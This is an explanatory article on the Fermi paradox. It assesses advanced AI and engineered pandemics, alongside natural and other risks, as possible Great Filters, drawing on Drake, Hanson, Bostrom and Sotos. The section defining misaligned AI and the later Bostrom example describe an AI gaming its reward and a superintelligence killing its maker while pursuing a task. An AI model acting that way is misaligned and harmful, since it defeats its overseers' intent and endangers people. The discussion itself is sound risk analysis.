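# Advanced AI and engineered pandemics as ways technological civilisations might destroy themselves

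## The silent sky and the lifetime of civilisations

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of places where technological civilisations could have arisen and the lack of any sign of one beyond Earth. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. One answer is that civilisations tend to destroy themselves before they spread through space, and some writers now think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or engineered disease is the most likely cause. Astronomers were already arguing about self-destruction in the early 1960s, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind.

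The paradox has force because the galaxy is old enough for a single early civilisation to have filled it. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) repeats a standard estimate that one civilisation settling new stars at a moderate rate would fill the Milky Way in a few million years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old. Such a civilisation's works should also be detectable. In *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, the German radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner (1973) pointed out that a civilisation using the whole output of its star must still shed that energy as heat, at infrared wavelengths of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Astronomers had by then found about a dozen infrared stars, but all of them seemed to be ordinary stars that were still forming.

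### The Drake equation

In 1961 the American astronomer Frank Drake wrote down an equation to organise the first scientific meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). It gives N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy whose signals we might pick up:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The first six factors multiply to give the number of new communicating civilisations per year. Multiplying that by L, the average time each one lasts, gives the number that exist at once. Similarly, a shop where two customers arrive every minute and stay for ten minutes will have about twenty people in it. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1963) gave every factor a value in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*.

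| Factor | Meaning | Sagan's value |
|---|---|---|
| R | New stars per year in the galaxy | 10 |
| fp | Fraction of stars with planets | 1 |
| ne | Planets per system with conditions that suit life | 1 |
| fl | Fraction of those planets on which life starts | 1 |
| fi | Fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves | 0.1 |
| fc | Fraction of those on which a technical civilisation arises | 0.1 |
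| L | Average number of years for which others can detect a civilisation | 10 million |

The first six factors multiply to 0.1, so N is a tenth of L. Sagan reasoned that if civilisations destroy themselves within a century of learning to communicate across space, the galaxy holds fewer than ten at any time. If they survive that century, he thought, they will probably last a hundred million years or more, and the galaxy holds over ten million.

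Sagan settled on an average lifetime, L, of ten million years because he thought it reasonable that at least a few per cent of civilisations would avoid destroying themselves. Self-destruction keeps L short only if almost no civilisations escape it. If 95 in 100 die almost at once and the other five last 200 million years, the average is still ten million.

Others chose different numbers and reached the same conclusion. Drake guessed 10,000 for both N and L, so, as *The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time* (2017) points out, he took the other factors to multiply to about one. Sotos credits von Hoerner, Sagan and the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii with concluding early on that the equation's precision depended mainly on L, which was uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Shklovskii had written a textbook on the subject with Sagan, but according to *The Drake Equation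 at 60* (2021), he later renounced SETI on the grounds that civilisations destroy themselves before they can make contact.

This ranking of the unknowns depends on some confident guesses about biology. Sagan set fl at one partly because he thought life had probably begun at least twice in our own solar system. The introduction to Kaplan's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1971), a Soviet collection first published in Russian in 1969, said more cautiously that the chance of life starting might be negligible even in ideal conditions, since no one could prove otherwise. If so, L is no longer the most important unknown, and we may be alone, as some later estimates allow.

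L has hardly become easier to estimate. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) still sets it apart from the other six factors. *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Milky Way Galaxy* (2020) simulates the galaxy with a fixed probability that intelligent life annihilates itself in each million-year step, but does not estimate that probability.

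### How a civilisation's time might end

Von Hoerner had offered an early list of endings in a 1961 article in the journal *Science*. Two drives, he thought, had pushed technology forward on Earth: the struggle for domination and the wish for an easy life. The struggle leads to complete destruction and the easy life to biological or mental degeneration. He named four ways in which a technological civilisation could finish:

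- the destruction of all life on the planet
- the destruction of the intelligent beings only
- mental or physical degeneration
- a loss of interest in science and technology

Von Hoerner put the average lifetime at about 6,500 years. With Sagan's values for the other factors, that would leave about 650 civilisations in the galaxy. Sagan called the estimate very pessimistic. Von Hoerner also expected several technological species to arise in turn on the same planet, hundreds of millions of years apart, so the end of one need not prevent another from arising.

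His 1973 paper contains a calculation that anticipates much of the later argument. Weapon systems become obsolete every seven years or so, and each changeover might upset the balance of power. If each changeover carries a 10 per cent chance of war, the chance of staying at peace is 0.9 after one and 0.81 after two, and it drops below a half after 46 years. The 10 per cent is an assumption, but risk can accumulate in the same way with other technologies. If a modest risk keeps recurring and never falls, disaster eventually becomes close to certain.

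The same paper also shows the risk of extrapolation. Von Hoerner fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures and found that it reached infinity in 2026. He took this to mean that something drastic had to change, and growth did slow.

Von Hoerner guessed that civilisations which survive their crises become so stable and sober that they no longer want great enterprises and turn to other interests. He thought this explained the silence better than outright destruction did.

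*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) notes that L is strictly the time for which a civilisation communicates, and that it can end because the civilisation has turned into something mute or invisible. The University of Texas lecture *Average Lifetime of Technological Civilization* gives an L of only decades for a civilisation that survives but gives up trying to communicate. A short L would therefore be weak evidence of self-destruction, even if we could measure it.

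The idea that civilisations are short-lived also met an early objection. A later chapter of Kaplan's collection considers three explanations for the absence of visible engineering in the sky: civilisations are extremely rare, they are all still at an early stage, or they do not last. The third works only if every civilisation unavoidably perishes early in its technological phase, which the chapter calls a "monstrous determinism" and does not accept.

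### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, put the problem in a form that most writers now use. The Drake equation counts civilisations that exist at the same time as ours. Hanson's starting point is that no civilisation, in the whole past that we can see, has expanded on a scale that changes the look of the stars. He lists nine steps between a suitable star and that kind of expansion:

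1. A suitable star system, with organic chemicals in it
2. Something able to copy itself, such as RNA
3. Simple cells, like those of bacteria
4. Complex cells, like those of plants and animals
5. Sex
6. Bodies made of many cells
7. Large-brained animals that use tools
8. Humanity's present stage
9. A colonisation explosion, in which settlers spread from star to star

The visible universe has about a billion trillion stars. If each of the nine steps had a one-in-ten chance, one star in a billion would produce an expanding civilisation, and there would be about a trillion of them. Nobody has seen any, so one or more of the steps must be far less probable than it looks. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to give rise to a civilisation that expands visibly through space. The difficulty may lie in one step or be spread across several. In a version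 Hanson works through with eleven hard steps, a one-in-a-hundred chance at each would be enough to explain why we see no such civilisations.

The argument assumes that civilisations able to expand generally would. Hanson defends this assumption on evolutionary grounds. Most members of a civilisation may prefer to stay at home, but the descendants of the few who leave will come to outnumber everyone else's. A social explanation of the silence therefore has to show why even those few would stay at home, permanently and in nearly every civilisation. This is a serious difficulty for von Hoerner's sober survivors. A physical explanation avoids it, because if travel between the stars is effectively impossible, there is much less of a filter to explain.

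An early filter is a hard step before humanity's present stage, such as the origin of life, and a late filter is one after it. The silence roughly fixes how improbable the whole path to an expanding civilisation is, so the easier the past steps were, the harder the remaining ones must be. Suppose the whole path succeeds once in a billion trillion tries. If the steps up to our stage succeed once in a hundred million trillion, humanity has one chance in ten of expanding. If they succeed once in a million, its chance is one in a thousand trillion.

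This is why Hanson regards evidence of life elsewhere as bad news. Microbes that had evolved independently on Mars would show that the first steps are easy, making it more likely that the hard part lies ahead of us. A radio signal from another civilisation would be worse, because it would show that nearly all the steps behind us are easy.

Hanson suspects that most of the filter lies in the evolution of life and intelligence. He also considers nuclear war and ecological disaster, and finds it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids them. Even that would leave most of the filter unexplained, because the filter has to account for a factor of a billion trillion.

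### Extinction, collapse and the two technologies

Writers on these subjects use "the end of civilisation" to mean several things. Extinction is the death of every member of a species. Collapse is the loss of technological society, with survivors who might rebuild it. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of a civilisation's potential. It therefore includes a collapse from which nobody recovers, and also the "irreversible stagnation" that von Hoerner feared, in which everyone could be alive and well. Permanence matters most for explaining the silent sky, because even if a civilisation took ten thousand years to rebuild after a collapse, that delay would be very short compared with the age of the galaxy.

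Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. If its makers reward a system for a high score, it may learn, without any malice, to get that score in ways they would have forbidden. More capable systems may be harder to stop.

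An engineered pandemic is caused by a pathogen that people have deliberately made or altered. Sotos stresses that such a pathogen, because it copies itself, could spread worldwide at low cost and without heavy industry. He also cites a 2016 warning from advisers to the US president that engineered microorganisms might soon give skilled individuals as well as states serious destructive power.

### Two separate questions

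A technology must meet a much stricter standard to explain the silent sky than to endanger humanity. A moderate chance of disaster on a single planet is already reason for alarm. But to explain the silence, a technology would have to stop nearly every civilisation that reached it, a condition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has spelled out. It would also have to leave nothing behind that expands in its makers' place.

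A misaligned superintelligence could destroy a civilisation without explaining the silent sky. It could kill every human being and then carry on with its own projects, which might well require the matter and energy of other stars. Hanson counts machine intelligences among the plausible colonists of space. If such systems had regularly replaced their makers, astronomers would be able to observe the machines.

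## Which causes of extinction could stop nearly every civilisation

AI and engineered disease are only two of the ways in which writers have imagined a civilisation ending. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted the possibilities into four groups, with names adapted from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper:

- Bangs, in which a sudden accident or attack wipes out the intelligent life that began on Earth
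- Crunches, in which people live on but never reach a more advanced stage
- Shrieks, in which an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a sliver of what was possible and desirable
- Whimpers, in which an advanced civilisation gradually loses almost everything worth having

He listed the bangs in rough order of probability, as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth and a genetically engineered pathogen fifth. Natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming were the last three. He left out supervolcanoes, supernovae and a gradual loss of fertility because he thought them too unlikely to cause human extinction.

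Bostrom groups disasters by what humanity would lose, not by what astronomers elsewhere would see. If nearly every civilisation suffered a crunch, that would explain the silent sky as well as a bang would. A shriek might not explain it, because a superintelligence that took over the world with faulty goals could still send out ships. One of his whimpers is a race to colonise space in which the winners use all their resources for further colonisation, which would be easy to detect.

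### Four conditions

In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) argued that a technology could act as a late Great Filter only if virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations eventually discover it and the discovery almost universally leads to existential disaster.

Both conditions are hard to meet. Suppose a million civilisations within reach of Earth got as far as we have. If 99 in 100 of them discovered some fatal technology and it destroyed every one that did, ten thousand would remain, and a single expanding civilisation could fill the galaxy.

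To explain the silence, the disaster must also come before the civilisation has spread, because a catastrophe on the home planet would not stop ships that had already left. The time available may be short. Bostrom thought that humanity might build self-copying probes within decades, centuries or millennia. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that automated industry could spread between the stars quite cheaply and without any people on board. By his figures, a civilisation that launched one ten-kilogram probe a year for 10,000 years could send one to each of about 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. If a technology usually took a million years to cause a disaster, the disaster would therefore come too late to explain much of the silence.

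The other requirement is that the disaster leaves no successor that spreads instead, whether machines or another species.

Measured against these four conditions, the usual candidates come out very unevenly. "Open" marks a point that neither evidence nor argument has settled.

| Cause | Nearly all civilisations meet it | Nearly always ends in lasting disaster | Strikes before they spread | No successor spreads |
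|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Yes, given time | No | Rarely | Probably |
| Supervolcano | Unknown | No | Rarely | Probably |
| Nearby stellar explosion | Yes, given time | Doubtful | Rarely | Probably |
| Natural pandemic | Probably | No | Yes | Probably |
| Nuclear war | Probably | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| Climate change and environmental ruin | Probably | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
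| Runaway nanotechnology | Unknown | Open | Open | Open |
| Permanent totalitarian rule | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably | Yes, while it lasts |
| Falling birth rates | Open | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Engineered pandemic | Probably | Open | Probably | Probably |
| Misaligned AI | Probably | Open | Probably | Doubtful |

### Natural disasters and humanity's long survival

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars strike at random. Bostrom pointed out that even if they destroyed many civilisations, others would escape by luck, and some of those could go on to colonise the universe. The time between such disasters also seems to be long compared with the time a civilisation needs to start spreading.

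Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how high the natural risk could be. Adding up the known hazards would have missed any unknown ones, so they started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly probability of extinction is a small constant μ, the probability of lasting t years is:

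P = e^(−μt)

If the yearly extinction risk μ were 1 in 14,000, our species would have had less than one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so a higher rate is unlikely but far from impossible. If we count instead from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the yearly risk that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival is 1 in 870,000.

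One objection is that anyone who estimates the risk will find a record of survival, however dangerous the past was, because nobody would be here to make the estimate if humanity had died out early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with models in which a new species must reach some further stage, such as language or science, before it can study its own past. In the simplest model, correcting for this effect always raised their limits by less than a factor of two.

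This is because high extinction rates leave little time for scientists to appear. If a species typically died out within a thousand years, the few that produced scientists would have had to do so in about that time, and those scientists would look back on a much shorter history than ours. The bias becomes severe only if scientists take a very long time to appear and have practically no chance of appearing early. The researchers found this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

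The frequency of known hazards fits these limits. An asteroid at least five kilometres across hits Earth about once every six million years. The vast lava flows that geologists link to mass extinctions occur every 20 to 30 million years. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

Even if the risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, about half of all civilisations would last another 10,000 years, and nearly 99 per cent would if it were 1 in 870,000. Other planets may be more dangerous than Earth, but nearly all of them would have to be far more dangerous for natural disasters to explain why we have found no sign of other civilisations. A civilisation close to space travel can also defend itself against some of these hazards. According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh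 and Higgins, 2025), astronomers have worked out the paths of 95 per cent of asteroids more than a kilometre wide.

Natural pandemics are much more frequent, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how one could be the main cause of human extinction.

The calculation works only for dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history, so it is no reassurance about new technology. People have lived with volcanoes for 200,000 years but with nuclear weapons for only about 80. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. At those odds, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate, if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their highest limit for all natural causes together.

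New technology can also make old hazards worse. A government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum, who similarly cautions that the estimate leaves out how natural threats might interact with the weak points of modern civilisation.

### Collapse and recovery

Nuclear war is a stronger candidate. The physics is the same everywhere, so most civilisations would probably discover nuclear weapons before they could travel to other stars. But it is doubtful whether using these weapons would end nearly all of those civilisations for good. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report one estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, while another group of modellers expects less soot in the atmosphere and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear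 war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

The survivors might never rebuild. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that we may already have used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals that a primitive society would need, although surviving records of our technology would help. But this would explain the silence only if rebuilding failed almost everywhere and on every attempt. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth. Bostrom later wrote that civilisations there could have failed a thousand times and still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago.

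*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures for humanity over a thousand years. In its model, a civilisation collapses if it exhausts its resources or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for up to about a century before starting again with some of its resources restored. In the worst of the ten futures, the civilisation is active 38 per cent of the time.

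The researchers suggest that such interruptions could help explain why we detect no signals, but the effect is small. If civilisations were active 38 per cent of the time, the number detectable at any moment would fall by less than a factor of three. The simulation also assumes that civilisations recover, so it cannot show whether a collapse might be permanent.

Environmental ruin could be just as widespread. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any intelligent civilisation. Civilisations that tried it may have collapsed, and those that grew more slowly would not have reached us yet. But as before, a collapsed civilisation might recover. The slow-growth explanation is also hard to reconcile with Ivliev's figures, because sending one small probe a year would not require rapid growth.

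ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who judge the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low. They also cite Luke Kemp and colleagues, who reply that researchers have barely explored the worst cases.

Under the stricter standard in Hanson's essay *Two Types of Future Filters*, even a disaster that killed every human might only delay technological civilisation on Earth. The planet should remain habitable for about another 1.5 billion years, and if other animals survived, large brains and technology could evolve again.

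A planet that loses one technological species might later produce another, which is a good reason to dismiss one-off accidents as a cause that could stop nearly every civilisation. It is a much weaker objection to the idea of a technological trap, because the next species would discover the same technology. If only one civilisation in a million survives the discovery, a planet that produced five technological species in turn would still have only about five chances in a million of producing a survivor.

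### World government and nanotechnology

Hanson also describes a filter that need not kill anybody. A world government confined to one star system might fear that colonists would escape its control and eventually outgrow it, so it might forbid them to leave. Bostrom had earlier suggested that such a regime could protect itself from revolt through advanced surveillance or mind control.

This would explain the silence if it happened nearly everywhere and never ended. Hanson admits that it is not terribly likely, but he does not find it obviously less likely than a disaster that kills all life on a planet. Permanence seems the weakest part of this explanation, because the ban would have to hold for as long as the civilisation lasted, perhaps hundreds of millions of years, and a single lapse might let a ship get away.

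Runaway nanotechnology is harder to rule out. Bostrom described bacteria-sized robots that could copy themselves and feed on organic matter. He expected them to be easier to build than to defend against, and hard to regulate because they would need neither rare isotopes nor large factories. They could consume the whole biosphere, which a pathogen limited to one host could not. But in 2025 ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins still classed such manufacturing as theoretical. Until someone shows that these robots are possible, there is little reason to think that nearly every civilisation builds them.

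### Falling birth rates

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that intelligent species die out because they stop having enough children. He gives four reasons to expect this on other planets:

- The species reaches the top of its food chain, so it evolves to have fewer young.
- Medicine keeps most of those young alive.
- Contraception and abortion allow the species to control its own reproduction.
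- Life becomes comfortable enough for other pursuits to compete with raising children.

On Earth, the average number of births per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a stable population needs about 2.1. Dougan expects the figure to settle at about 1.35. He forecasts that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and drop to about 10,000 around the year 3000. If births fell to 0.6 per woman, which he gives as South Korea's current rate, the population would shrink to 10,000 by 2434.

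These forecasts extend a trend of a few decades over many centuries. Dougan notes that no advanced economy has ever reversed a falling birth rate, but that record also covers only decades.

Average birth rates also hide differences between groups. Hanson's argument about colonists applies here. If some families or cultures keep having many children, and their children do the same, their descendants will eventually make up most of the population. The species would die out only if birth rates stayed low in every group.

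Even if Dougan is right about humanity, the decline would take centuries, which might be long enough to send out probes. He replies that a shrinking population may lose the inventors and workers such projects need.

Machines could fill that gap, and Dougan acknowledges that they might carry on after their makers had died out. But he argues that machines will never become conscious, so they will remain tools and stop working when the last person dies. His evidence is that we see no machines colonising the galaxy, which is circular because the empty galaxy is what he set out to explain. It is also unclear why consciousness should matter, since a probe that copies itself needs only instructions, materials and energy, and could go on using them after its makers had died out.

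### Why AI and biotechnology remain

Almost any biological civilisation would have a reason to learn how to alter living things, if only to cure disease, but that knowledge could also make disease worse. Bostrom gives the example of Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated animals and half the vaccinated ones.

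Only states have had nuclear weapons so far, but small groups could eventually gain access to engineered pathogens, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also warn. A civilisation's survival would then depend on the restraint of far more people. The argument's main weakness is that a pathogen might not kill everyone, and survivors might rebuild.

AI is useful for nearly every purpose, including space travel. If Ivliev is right that interstellar expansion depends on autonomous machines, most civilisations will develop advanced AI before they spread. A late filter would have to act in that same period. They might also get only one attempt at making AI safe because, as Bostrom observed of existential risks in general, a civilisation can't learn from a mistake that destroys it.

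AI is a weaker explanation because the AI could outlast the civilisation it destroys. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant computer, killing the person who asked. A machine capable of that might also spread to other solar systems.

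## The view that engineered pathogens end technological civilisations

The case for engineered disease as a late filter is mostly about individuals, not governments. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, the mathematician Joshua Cooper (2013) argued that every species able to travel in space will almost immediately learn to rewrite its own biology, because the computers used to build its rockets can also decode its genes. He argued that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. This could happen without a war or a hostile state, and even if nearly everyone were harmless, because it takes only one person.

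Spaceflight and genetic engineering did arrive close together on Earth. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, and biologists first deliberately built a new DNA molecule in 1972. But a species that can reach its own moon may be centuries away from settling another star system. Cooper's argument explains the lack of evidence for other civilisations only if they nearly always release a fatal pathogen in that interval.

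### Why every civilisation would want biotechnology

Sotos, a physician, expects the demand for medicine to make biotechnology universal, since even a society that would never fund bombs will gladly fund medical research. The technology also arrives while the population is dense and still lives on one planet, where a single pandemic could reach almost everybody.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) uses gene drives to show how closely benefit and harm are linked. Gene drives spread an altered gene through a wild population and might wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. This great medical advance for people would also be a weapon that exterminated another species.

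This is a good reason to think that most civilisations would acquire the knowledge, at least if their members catch infectious diseases, but a weaker reason to think that they would let many people use it. A society can want cures and still restrict who works with dangerous organisms. Estimating how many people could do harm therefore requires separate evidence.

### A model with two numbers

In Sotos's model, E is the number of actors able to end civilisation, and P is the probability that a given actor does so in any one year. Sotos defines the end of civilisation as a loss of technology so deep that people could no longer, for example, communicate between the stars, though many of them might survive.

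The chance that one actor does not end civilisation in a given year is 1 − P. If the actors behave independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − P)^E. The chance that the civilisation is still going after y years is therefore:

S = (1 − P)^(Ey)

Setting S to one half gives the median lifetime, by which half of all such civilisations have ended:

median = ln 0.5 / (E × ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.7 / (EP)

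The approximation works because −ln(1 − P) is always only slightly larger than P when P is small. The mean lifetime, 1 / (−E × ln(1 − P)), is therefore always slightly less than 1/(EP), which gives Sotos an upper limit on L, the lifetime in the Drake equation. The product EP is in effect the hazard rate, the yearly probability that a civilisation ends if it has lasted so far.

Suppose that 10,000 people could end civilisation and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in any year. The yearly risk, EP, is then 1 in 1,000, and civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of ending within about ten years. A million people with a one-in-a-billion chance each would create the same risk. Half of such civilisations would end within about 700 years, and half of the remainder in each 700 years after that.

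| Years with a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 | Civilisations still going |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99 in 100 |
| 700 | 1 in 2 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 56,000 | 1 in a trillion trillion |

Sotos bases his claim to have found a possible Great Filter on the last row. Even if each of the billion trillion stars in the visible universe had produced a civilisation, probably none would last 56,000 years. The result does not require people to be wicked or reckless, since a one-in-a-billion chance per person per year sounds very safe.

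But the filter is slow. If a million civilisations reached our stage with this hazard rate, about 45 would last the 10,000 years needed for Ivliev's programme of probe launches. The hazard rate would have to be about 1 in 20 a year, which means a median lifetime of 14 years, for only one civilisation in a billion trillion to survive its first thousand years. The model also gives every civilisation the same E and P, although real ones would surely differ.

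### How many people could do it

To estimate E, Sotos turned to PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. About 1.56 million people had written papers on genetic techniques, and about 180,000 of them had written five or more between 2008 and 2015. He used such counts as a stand-in for the number of people with enough skill. In the 2021 essay he worked out the median lifetime of civilisation for groups of several sizes, giving each member a one-in-a-million chance per year:

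| Who could end civilisation | E | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| People and families with at least a billion dollars | 2,755 | 251 years |
| An imagined group of molecular biologists | 3,000 | 231 years |
| A larger imagined group | 30,000 | 23 years |
| Authors of five or more papers on genetic techniques | 180,000 | 3.8 years |

Sotos includes billionaires because an attacker might need money as well as knowledge, to hire staff and buy equipment. Nobody knows how much that would cost. He counts 228 people and families who could spend ten billion dollars and about two dozen who could spend fifty billion. With only two dozen actors, his formula gives a median civilisation lifespan of nearly 29,000 years. The median varies more than a hundredfold depending on the assumed cost.

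Authorship is a poor measure of capability, because someone can publish five papers on wheat genes without knowing anything about pandemics. Sotos admits that "sophisticated knowledge" has no clear definition and that only people who know how to end civilisation should count, but he does not show that anyone knows this. He treats the existence of a pathogen that could end civilisation as a reasonable hypothesis that no one can reject. If biology makes such a pathogen impossible to create, E is zero, however many people publish papers.

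Sotos offers one piece of evidence that the skills exist. During the dispute over whether scientists had made the covid-19 virus, he noticed nobody claiming that scientists lacked the ability. That suggests experts think people can engineer a virus that spreads worldwide. But covid-19 came nowhere near ending civilisation, as Sotos agrees, so this is weak evidence of how many people could make a pathogen that would.

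Civilisation's survival since 2015 provides a rough check on these estimates. If 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, it would have had about a 14 per cent chance of lasting until now. If all 1.56 million authors had posed that risk, the chance of survival would have been about one in 30 million. The highest combinations of E and P therefore look wrong. With a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of survival would have been 99 per cent. E may also have grown since 2015, as tools became cheaper and AI began to help with laboratory work.

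Sotos shows that the formula works even when actors are not equally dangerous. An actor three times as likely as the others to end civilisation counts as three actors. This makes a head count even less informative. If 180,000 biologists each had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending civilisation and one more person had a one-in-a-thousand chance, that person would account for about 85 per cent of the total risk. In Sotos's example, giving just one of the 2,755 billionaires a 15 per cent chance per year cuts the median from 251 years to 4.2.

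### Whether anyone would try, and whether it would work

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which sought biological weapons specifically to cause human extinction, and R.I.S.E., a group that hoped to protect nature by destroying most of humanity. Neither group had the means. P concerns people with both the ability and the will, and there is no record of such people from which to estimate it. Perhaps long scientific training excludes most of those who would do this, but Sotos warns that highly intelligent people can also become malevolent or ill.

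Attempted biological attacks have been infrequent, though the count depends on what researchers include. *From pandemics to preparedness* lists 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* lists 123 events involving biological agents from 1990 to 2020, but that total includes ricin, a poison that cannot spread from person to person. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume about one incident a year. In the American risk assessment they draw on, 24 crimes with biological agents led to one death. Of the 42 terrorist incidents it covers, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone; five people died.

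These attackers mostly failed even at modest aims, which counts against any model in which a determined person always succeeds. Sotos's formula formally avoids this problem by counting only people whose attack would work. If we instead count everyone who might try, we have to multiply EP by the chance of success. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, a median of 700 years would become 70,000.

Governments have had far more skill and money than terrorists, yet most have stayed away from biological weapons. *The Germy Paradox* asks why so few states have had programmes since the 1970s if these weapons are as cheap and deadly as people fear. They may be harder to make than they seem. Or governments may have little use for a weapon that could spread back and kill their own citizens, in which case their restraint is no evidence of what someone who wants everybody dead would do.

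Millett and Snyder-Beattie made several rough estimates of the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from biological weapons and dangerous research. For research on pathogens that could cause pandemics, they started with the risk assessment's figure for laboratory accidents in the United States and multiplied it by eight to cover deliberate misuse and research elsewhere. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary.

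For terrorism, they extrapolated from past chemical and biological attacks, in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. This gives about a 14 in a million chance that an attack kills more than five billion people. They assumed that there would be one attack a year and that one in ten attacks this deadly would lead to extinction. They treated warfare similarly.

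| Basis of the estimate | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Research on potential pandemic pathogens | 1 in 60 million to 1 in 1.25 million |
| Biological warfare | 1 in 2 million |
| Terrorism | 1 in 700,000 |
| A 2008 survey of conference participants, spread evenly over the years to 2100 | About 1 in 4,500 |
| Sotos's example | 1 in 1,000 |

Sotos's example is about 700 times the terrorism estimate. Part of the gap is definitional, because Sotos counts a collapse from which people recover, which would not be an existential catastrophe. Neither side has firm numbers. The terrorism estimate extrapolates from attacks that kill a handful of people to one that kills five billion, and the survey's respondents were guessing. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also say their historical models leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, which is technology that puts advanced biological weapons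 within reach of many more people. But if the terrorism estimate were right and the risk stayed constant, the median lifetime of a civilisation would be about 500,000 years. Engineered disease would then barely help explain why we detect no other civilisations, though it would still be well worth preventing on Earth.

Sotos's formula also assumes that actors behave independently. If attacks instead came in waves of ten, perhaps because the same war provoked them all, the same number of attacks would put civilisation at risk a tenth as often, and its median lifetime would be ten times longer. If an attack needed several people to cooperate, any one of them could refuse or warn the authorities. But dependence can also increase the risk, since one person's discovery might give thousands of others the means to attack.

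### Defence

In Sotos's model, a vaccine or warning system can only lower E, by reducing the number of people whose attack would succeed. E and P then stay fixed for as long as the civilisation lasts. A defence that kept improving would make much more difference. If the hazard rate started at 1 in 1,000 a year and halved every century, the total risk over all future time would be only about 13 per cent, so most civilisations would never succumb.

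Sotos doubts that defence can keep up, even with specialised software, and concludes that offence will come first and be stronger. Microbes can spread widely before anyone has developed and distributed a countermeasure. Repairing a living body takes more understanding than damaging one, and treatments also have to be safe. Defenders have to prepare for every line of attack that an attacker might choose. Some medical research even aims to get treatments past the body's own defences.

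These are good reasons to expect defence to lag in the early years, but they do not show that it would still lag after tens of thousands of years on nearly every inhabited planet, as the filter requires. They also apply less to simple measures such as physical distancing than to drugs and vaccines, because distancing does not depend on a detailed understanding of the virus. Sotos calls distancing a powerful defence against covid-19 when people used it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think better diagnosis, vaccines and surveillance could reduce the risk of extinction from disease by many orders of magnitude.

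Sotos sees some hope. He wants societies to lower E by controlling the most dangerous tools and P by making people less likely to use them, and he credits both strategies with containing nuclear weapons for 75 years. If both can also work for biology, some civilisations might avoid a short lifetime.

### Collapse comes before extinction

Cooper also simulated a world in which no single pathogen kills everyone. As Sotos reports it, a population of ten billion grows by 2 per cent a year, and each person has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a pathogen that kills half the population. Extinction takes 8,000 years on average.

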